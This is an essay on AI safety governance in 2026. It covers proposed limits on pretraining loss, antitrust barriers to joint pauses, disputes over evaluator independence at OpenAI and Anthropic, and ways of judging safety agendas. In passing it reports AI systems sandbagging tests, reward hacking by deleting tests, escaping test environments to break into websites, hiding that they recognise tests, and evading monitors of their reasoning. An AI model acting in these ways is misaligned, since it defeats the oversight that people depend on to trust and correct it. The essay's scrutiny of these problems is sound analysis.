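| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
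| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer can stay within a limit by making its model look worse, for instance by leaving text that resembles the test text out of the training data. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which would raise the risk of reward hacking. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) draws a further problem from Kaplan's post. Companies waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better training methods, so their progress might resume with a jump.

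Kaplan added some evidence that better pretraining may help alignment. Anthropic's automated tests gave its larger recent models lower scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He warned that larger models also detect tests more often, so part of the improvement may appear only in tests.

He conceded, in Pachocki's favour, that a better-pretrained model can do more reasoning internally without writing it down, which weakens the monitors that read written reasoning. Pretraining loss is therefore a relevant warning for anyone worried about whether people can still monitor AI, even though it misses much of what makes a model useful.

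Another objection is that the scores are hard to compare. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which rivals can't see. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text with each one. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also said companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

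Companies could probably compare their pretrained models without revealing their data to each other. An outside evaluator could run every company's model on a secret collection of text, divide each model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and share the scores.

Several yardsticks are now on offer, and each leaves a different way round:

| Yardstick | Main attraction | Way round it |
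|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Still informative after old benchmarks become too easy | More reinforcement learning |
| Capability score after training | Measures what a model can do | Underperforming on purpose in tests |
| Computing power used in training | Easy to define | More efficient training methods |
| Share of compute spent on making models more capable | Restrains the speed of research directly | Labelling capability work as something else |

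Compute is the oldest of these measures. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, many of them far less, so the threshold already misses some very capable models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the last measure, under which companies would log every job on their chips and publish a summary. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

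The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. OpenAI never proposed using perplexity alone, and Pachocki had listed the problem with reinforcement learning among the weaknesses of his own idea. Kaplan prefers a mixture of capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. He would add resident outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Kaplan's figures are a decisive argument against a limit on loss alone, but not against using loss as an early warning that triggers the other tests.

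The choice of measure also affects which company has to stop first. A company with excellent pretraining would reach a loss limit before a rival that had focused on reinforcement learning. Each company knows roughly where it stands on each measure, and outsiders mostly don't, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a neutral judge of which measure is best.

### Stopping together

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down alone. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. In each case, a rival that kept going could win customers and still benefit from any safety the pause produced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*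 (2026) described growing agreement in the industry that no company can risk slowing down alone.

Altman and Brockman raised the related difficulty that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A company willing to stop if its rivals did would still need to see that they had. Publishing loss curves helps with that, which is one reason to welcome the exchange even if nobody ever sets a limit on loss. But it also shows rivals how far ahead or behind the publisher is.

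Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected American engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to limit AI would differ in holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but EU law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development unless the companies can show benefits that consumers share.

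Antitrust concerns affect how companies phrase their plans. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that companies could adopt individually, and a company that decides alone to stop takes much less legal risk than one that agrees to stop with its competitors. But an individual promise is also a weaker commitment, because the company can withdraw it without breaking an agreement. A 1984 American law reduces the damages that registered joint research ventures can face, but it probably doesn't cover a promise not to train a model, because that isn't research.

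A government could remove the legal problem by imposing the limit itself. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. On 30 November Dario Amodei called for legislation on risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. President Trump has resisted new rules. He called the White House accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

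## Keeping research independent of those who pay for it

As long as AI companies regulate themselves, outsiders learn about the risks mostly from people whom a company can reward or shut out. A safety researcher at a developer depends on it for her salary, her shares and the models she studies. An evaluator can refuse a developer's money but still needs its permission to see anything important. A nonprofit may have no dealings with developers but still depend on donations from their shareholders. These kinds of dependence need different remedies. For instance, refusing a company's money does not stop the company from denying an evaluator access.

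### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on its most important safety projects. All three had recently voiced alarm in public. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was free to say so.

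Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. According to his account, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. He learned that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put anything in writing. He answered that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

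Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that others would follow unless employees took a stand.

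OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They would not give details because they generally keep employment matters private and thought a public argument would settle nothing. They also said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

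Both sides agree that the dispute involved information shared with outsiders. If Korbak gave METR material that OpenAI had never agreed to share, many employers would have dismissed him. If he answered METR's questions as usual and his managers disliked the answers, they punished him for doing the work they had assigned. METR presumably knows what it received from him, but it would need OpenAI's consent to publish anything confidential.

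OpenAI's record makes suspicion reasonable. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Both had worked on safety teams. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that he had taken security concerns to the board. That year Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune that staff who tried to publish on the risks of AGI felt a chilling effect, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. Until Vox reported on the practice in May 2024, OpenAI also threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. None of this proves that OpenAI acted in bad faith in 2026.

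The dismissals can discourage the remaining staff whichever account is true, because nobody there knows what the three were dismissed for. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI strongly agreed, but as thezvi pointed out, it would have said so in any case. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing such rules would be better evidence than a statement of support, because OpenAI would give up some of its freedom to dismiss people later.

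OpenAI did not immediately cut METR off. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Much of that work was probably done before the dismissals.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR is funded mostly by donations, plus a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations that employees of the leading companies make or direct. Developers do give it significant free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. In the six months to mid-August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so no developer could bankrupt it by withdrawing support, but a developer could still withhold the models METR needs for its evaluations.

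From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Rapid acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before safeguards were ready. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed them training measurements, computing budgets, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, but could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

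Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Benchmark scores alone gave a figure of 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The conclusion about the speed-up therefore relied on other internal evidence, most of which readers cannot see.

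Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

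METR found no serious bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This redaction matters especially because readers can't check a conclusion that METR itself held loosely.

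Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is also its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risk METR was studying. This is a serious argument, because an evaluator worried about speed should not publish instructions for increasing it. But the same argument would justify redacting anything embarrassing about how Anthropic trains its models, and McCandlish made it two weeks before the company's shares began trading. A government institute could test his argument without revealing the details to rivals by reading the full version and stating publicly whether the redactions were justified.

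METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa wrote that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little sense of how close to 2 Anthropic thought the figure was.

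The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have crossed it. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR may have hastened that announcement, although McCandlish had already promised a report on the subject.

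In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

### Who admits the evaluator

Anthropic has since given six METR employees hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

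Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August risk report, starts in that tier. If a review from this tier does not appear, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic blocked it or the evaluator is late. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

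Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate and should not depend on them financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test, but the operational test is harder to meet for evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices on its computers.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the two are too close. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

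Gyges is right that Anthropic can end its arrangement with embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot expel its supervisors, because they have legal authority. The charge that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic is weaker, since METR has twice published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike. Friendship could still affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask.

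### Donors with shares in AI companies

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to put any significant return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake was worth about $500 million in mid-November 2025, according to Forbes India. The couple and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI.

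After the move, neither of them gets richer when Anthropic does, but the amount they can give away still grows with Anthropic's share price. If the vehicle kept its shares, they are probably worth about $2 billion now, because Anthropic's valuation had risen to about four times its February level by the time it listed. A grant that slowed Anthropic down would therefore slightly reduce the money available for other causes. Few grantmakers would decide on that basis, and in November 2025 the stake was only about 2% of the $21 billion that Forbes India counted in Moskovitz's fortune and the couple's foundation. The couple may have more at stake in Meta, which also develops AI, since the fortune began with Facebook.

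Other large funders have similar ties. Jaan Tallinn of the Survival and Flourishing Fund led the same 2021 round, and Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences took part in it. Nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's assets are its interest in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American giving. If it does, the next group of donors will depend even more heavily on AI shares. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Because Coefficient Giving's Anthropic stake is small, this is more a forecast than a description of the present.

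Critics fear that such donors will favour research that companies like. A better monitoring tool helps a developer sell its models, while a campaign to stop training new ones hurts its sales. Transformer quoted a forum comment predicting that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her money because it serves Anthropic's interests. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. He has written that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. METR's rule on donations prevents METR from taking such donations, but each reviewer has to adopt such a rule for itself.

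The funders' defenders can point to the critics they support:

- Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, started with money from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, and Bengio now tells researchers to leave the leading companies.
- Coefficient Giving pays for Redwood Research, whose reviewer doubted part of OpenAI's evidence about its training error.
- METR has had support from Schmidt Sciences, a Longview Philanthropy fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
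- Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which printed Elmore's accusation.

Donors who work in the industry aren't all loyal to it either. Wang estimated that the roughly 1,400 people who had signed the petition to slow AI development made up 8% to 10% of employees at the leading companies.

These examples are evidence against the charge that AI money buys silence. They don't fully rebut the narrower charge, because most of these grantees examine a company's evidence or build safer systems and do not campaign to close the company down. Elmore's rejection proves little by itself, because a grantmaker with no shares might also doubt that a pause campaign can succeed, and funders seldom explain their refusals. A funder could settle some of the doubt by publishing how many proposals it rejected in each category, including campaigns against developers.

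### What a crash would do to one grantee

Suppose a nonprofit has a budget of $10 million and four sources of money. If each source cuts its giving in proportion to its losses, then

share of budget lost = sum over funders of (share of budget × share of funder's wealth in AI companies × fall in value)

With invented figures, and a fall of 80% in AI valuations, the loss is:

| Funder | Grant | Share of its wealth in AI companies | Money lost |
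|---|---|---|---|
| Large foundation | $5.0 million | 30% | $1.20 million |
| Staff of AI companies | $2.5 million | 100% | $2.00 million |
| Pooled fund | $1.5 million | 40% | $0.48 million |
| Government institute | $1.0 million | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $10.0 million | | $3.68 million |

The nonprofit loses 37% of its budget. The foundation gives twice as much as the staff donors but accounts for less of the loss, so a group that looks only at its biggest funder will miss the larger source of risk. If the staff donors stopped giving, the loss would reach 42%. If the foundation had signed a grant for several years and honoured it, the first year's loss would be 25%. Reserves equal to six months' spending would cover the 37% shortfall for about 16 months.

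If donors hold their wealth in AI shares, a crash could reduce funding for safety research while the research is still needed. Shares could fall because competition made powerful models cheap, even as the models kept improving. They could also fall after a disaster, when governments and the public would most want independent investigators. In other cases, a crash might mean that AI had stalled, so the need for safety research would fall along with the funding. A grantee can reduce the risk by asking donors to sell shares and put the cash aside before they promise it.

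### Safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | How to check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rights | A company burying a finding | Redacted evidence, and questions nobody asked | Read the terms, and compare reviews announced with reviews published |
| Disclosure | Hidden ties | The influence of ties that everyone knows about | Compare statements with share filings and staff's past employers |
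| Several funders | One donor closing a group overnight | Funders whose wealth rises and falls together | Add up the grants and estimate each funder's AI holdings |
| Recusal | Someone judging a friend's or employer's project | Colleagues who know what the absent person wants | Look for named recusals in the list of awards |
| Donors kept out of selection | A donor choosing flattering projects | A donor's influence over the topics, or over the next round | See who drafted the call, sat on the panel and could overrule it |
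| Whistleblower protection | Punishment for reporting danger to the authorities | Dismissals for another stated reason | Read the law and the company's policy, and follow court cases |

METR has the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions. Any evaluator could ask for this right, which burdens a developer very little. Without it, readers can't tell a heavily edited review from a complete one. METR has also asked developers to let evaluators interview staff in private, which would help evaluators learn about things they don't know to ask about.

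METR's rule on donations is a good safeguard, but it leaves gaps. As METR states it, the rule covers gifts that AI company employees make or direct. It doesn't seem to cover a gift from an Anthropic engineer to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, or a gift from an investor or a former employee who kept her shares. Under a stricter rule, groups would have to ask pooled funds where their money came from, and smaller groups might be able to accept almost nothing.

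Recusal works best when the organiser names who is recused and from which project. The Alignment Project could have done this for Bengio in one sentence when it announced LawZero's grant. The Alignment Project did keep donors out of selection better than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where Tallinn makes the final decisions.

Whistleblower protection is the hardest to apply to a case like Korbak's. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Once an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. An employee who warned her managers might have a claim, but one who told the same thing to an evaluator such as METR probably would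 not, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the recipients the law covers. In the meantime, a developer that embeds evaluators could specify in the evaluators' contract which subjects staff may discuss with them, and publish that part.

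## Judging whether an agenda is working

A team can spend ten years on a safety agenda that doesn't work, and the failure is hard to see. Safety researchers are trying to prevent disasters, and a year without one may mean that their methods worked or that none would have happened anyway. People therefore judge agendas by what they can check: papers, use of methods in real products, promises kept, grades from outside reviewers, and funders' reviews of their own grants. The agendas of 2014 to 2019 are a good test of these measures because they have had time to succeed or fail.

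### What became of the early agendas

Learning from human feedback is now a standard step in training chatbots. Christiano and colleagues tried it on Atari games in 2017, and Leike and colleagues built a plan around it in 2018. A keyword search of arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, finds 25 papers on the method from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, a 71-fold increase. Safety papers of all kinds grew about elevenfold over the same period, from 351 to 3,813. Many of the researchers who wrote the newer papers probably regard the method as ordinary engineering.

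In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to policy and communication without having solved the problems in its mathematical agenda. Lack of money probably wasn't the whole reason, since two cryptocurrency donors had given it nearly $20 million in 2021. By then most researchers expected powerful AI to come from large neural networks, and a theory of ideal agents gave them little to test on those networks.

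MIRI's agenda failed if measured by papers or adoption. But Soares and Fallenstein's warning that testing could never show a very capable machine to be safe has held up better than the research they proposed in response, because models now sometimes recognise when they are being tested. MIRI may have been right about the danger and wrong about which work would help, so the two are worth judging separately.

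### The five "Concrete Problems" ten years later

The list that Amodei and colleagues published in 2016 is easier to follow, because developers still meet all five problems.

| Problem in 2016 | A form it takes in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | An AI agent breaks into somebody's website while pursuing its task | Developers isolate and monitor agents, but have no general solution |
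| Reward hacking | A coding assistant deletes the test it should pass | Partial fixes. Google DeepMind still lists it as a main source of misalignment |
| Scalable oversight | Reviewers can't tell whether a model's work is correct | Human feedback is standard, and experiments with debate have had mixed results |
| Safe exploration | A model gets out of its test environment before release | Isolation, which failed at OpenAI in July 2026 |
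| Distributional shift | A model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use | New tools can sometimes detect that a model recognises a test |

The first and fourth problems now often occur together. Since July, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their makers had not foreseen or had forbidden, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian account of an AFP story. Some of the models reached the internet and got into websites, so far without major consequences.

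The problem of distributional shift has changed the most. In 2016 the worry was that a system would not notice that conditions had changed, as when an office robot tries to wash a pet with soap. Now the worry is that a model may notice when it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that found cases where the model believed it was facing a test but didn't say so. Signs of this appeared in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts and in under 1% of real use.

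"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predicted very well what would go wrong, but it has been less successful as a research programme. Only one of its five problems has produced a method that everybody uses, and that method works badly when people can't judge the answers.

### What counting can show

A genealogy that appeared online in 2026 is a starting point for tracing the whole field in this way. Its author recorded 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, a grant or an influential paper. Each entry lists a year, a source, an actor (one of 129), a research direction (one of 18) and the author's confidence in the entry. The author separately used keyword searches to count the papers in 23 directions, and concludes that directions rise, fade or become part of mainstream engineering, as human feedback did.

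The event counts partly reflect how hard the author looked. Excluding grants, the genealogy lists 27 events for 2013 to 2016 and 82 for the two and a half years to June 2026, nearly five times as many per year, but the author searched recent years in far more detail. If the search caught 20% of the earlier events and 60% of the later ones, the true numbers would be about 135 and 137, and the later annual rate would be only 1.6 times the earlier one. These percentages are invented for illustration, and the real ones are unknown.

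Paper counts have a different weakness, because they depend on the search terms. Removing the bare word "interpretability" from one search cut the count severalfold, since the word had matched papers from all over machine learning. Adding synonyms raises the count and can make a field seem to grow suddenly. A research direction can also remain active after it stops appearing in the event list. The last event listed under reward modelling is from 2017, but papers on it multiplied for years afterwards under the name "human feedback".

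The genealogy also reports that interpretability gets 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants would predict, but that figure counts only itemised grants, which leave out much of the field's funding. The genealogy is useful for finding out when something started and who was involved, but it is a poor basis for ranking directions by activity or need.

### Why adoption is an ambiguous sign

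A developer that builds a method into its products tests it more thoroughly than a journal referee does. But developers also adopt methods because they increase sales. Training on human feedback made chatbots better products, so it would probably have spread even if nobody had feared an AI catastrophe.

There is still a real safety case for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Before 2017, developers had no practical way to train a system towards a goal that nobody could write down as a formula, and they now use similar training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But it can also reward convincing mistakes, and it made models more profitable to scale up. Its success has not reassured Christiano, who helped to invent it. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) presented his Hinton Lectures in November under a headline in which he "finally sounds the alarm".

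Adoption is better evidence when it has drawbacks for the developer. Anthropic runs a monitor that screens every action of its internal agents. The monitor uses compute and sometimes blocks the agents, and customers never see it. Running it suggests that research on AI control has changed Anthropic's practices, although the company also has ordinary security reasons to protect its computers.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

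A developer can also point to rising scores on safety tests. In July 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether such scores measure anything beyond a model's general ability. Their method for chat models had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 models on 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put every test on the same scale.
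2. They found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

For *n* models with no ties, the agreement is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

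Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability, 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a test of helpfulness, and 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 on resistance to attack. The Spearman rank correlation with capability is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for resistance to attack. Someone who knew how capable the models were could have guessed most of the helpfulness ranking, but not the ranking on resistance to attack.

MT-Bench, a test of conversation that many researchers treated as a measure of alignment, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability. For Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 62.1%. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so MT-Bench tracked general ability at least as well as a typical ability test. Training compute predicted the two alignment scores almost equally well. A company could therefore train a bigger model,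 report a higher alignment score and call it safety progress, which Ren and colleagues named safetywashing.

A high correlation with capability means that the score would probably have risen without any safety research. The property being tested can still be important, because a more capable model may really cause fewer accidents. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues recommended that the makers of every new safety test report its correlation with capability, which takes little work once the models have taken the test.

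Their models are now at least two generations out of date. Today's larger models may also look safer partly because they recognize tests more often, as Kaplan warned about Anthropic's own scores, and a correlation with capability can't show how much of the improvement is real.

### Promises kept

Promises are easiest to check when they include a number, a date and a clear description of who gets what. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge had a number, but its wording allowed very different amounts of compute. A newer pledge is clearer. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

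- METR
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception
- Transluce, which builds tools for examining models
- Goodfire, the interpretability company

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge, because OpenAI decides what access each evaluation needs. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These are substantial rights, but an employee has wider access than that.

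Companies can also change their commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). One example is the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which thezvi described in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a plan of action that the company can alter at any time. thezvi also said the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

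Some commitments deserve revision, because companies wrote them before anyone knew what the models would be like. But a company that replaces its commitments with plans has almost no commitments left to break, so counting broken promises would make it look more reliable than before. Readers have to compare the old text with the new to see the change.

### Outside grades

The reviewers' complaint about weakened promises came from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known outside grading of AI companies. For the summer edition, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and protection against existential threats. The institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F.

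eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute gave the top three 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76.

The changes are too small to mean much. If the score is a plain average of seven reviewers' marks, one reviewer changing a company's mark by a whole letter would move it by 0.14, seven times Anthropic's gain. The institute also increased the number of indicators from 33 in 2025 to 37 in 2026. All three companies' scores rose in a year when the reviewers found them weakening their commitments, so a single grade can hide the change a reader cares about most.

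The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so a low grade can reflect a failure to respond as well as poor practice. Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of working, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some safeguards, such as monitoring users, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey.

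The institute wants the grades to put pressure on companies, and they probably do. The grades reflect how openly and carefully a company behaves, but they can't show whether its research agenda is right, because a company could publish every document the reviewers ask for and still be working on the wrong problem. The Index category most relevant to that question is existential safety, where the reviewers credited companies for interpretability research and for monitoring models' written reasoning, but still gave the industry its worst marks.

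### A funder's review of its own grants

Funders know what they paid for and what the grantee promised, so they could judge agendas better than most outsiders. But they also have reasons to judge their own grants favourably, and they publicise successes such as MATS without listing the failures.

A review is more useful if it covers every grant from a period, along with the applicants that the funder narrowly rejected. Suppose 30 of 100 grants led to work that other researchers use. If 24 of every 100 narrowly rejected applicants produced such work without the money, the grants probably made the difference in about six of the 30 cases. Funders seldom track what rejected applicants go on to do, although they have their names.

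Recording expectations in advance would also help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does this in a way, because its recommenders state how much they value each further dollar to each applicant. Years later, the fund could check whose favourites had done well and give those recommenders more money to allocate.

The timing of an evaluation matters as much as its method. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave one of its first grants to Christiano. A review three years later would have found a promising experiment with robots and video games. Even in 2021, the search of papers on human feedback found only 25. A funder that judged its grants after two years would have learned to prefer research that produces results quickly.

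### Anthropic revises its interpretability agenda

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team publicly changed its plans. For years its main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts work together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

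The old goal of mechanistic interpretability had run into difficulties across the field. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an outsider's history. In 2023 researchers found that networks represent concepts as combinations of artificial neurons, and they trained smaller programs to list the combinations. The method worked on very small networks, but on real models, different teams got different lists for the same model. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to unrelated text. For tasks such as lie detection, the lists mostly did no better than simpler methods.

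Lindsey's reasons concern urgency as well as difficulty:

- Models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.
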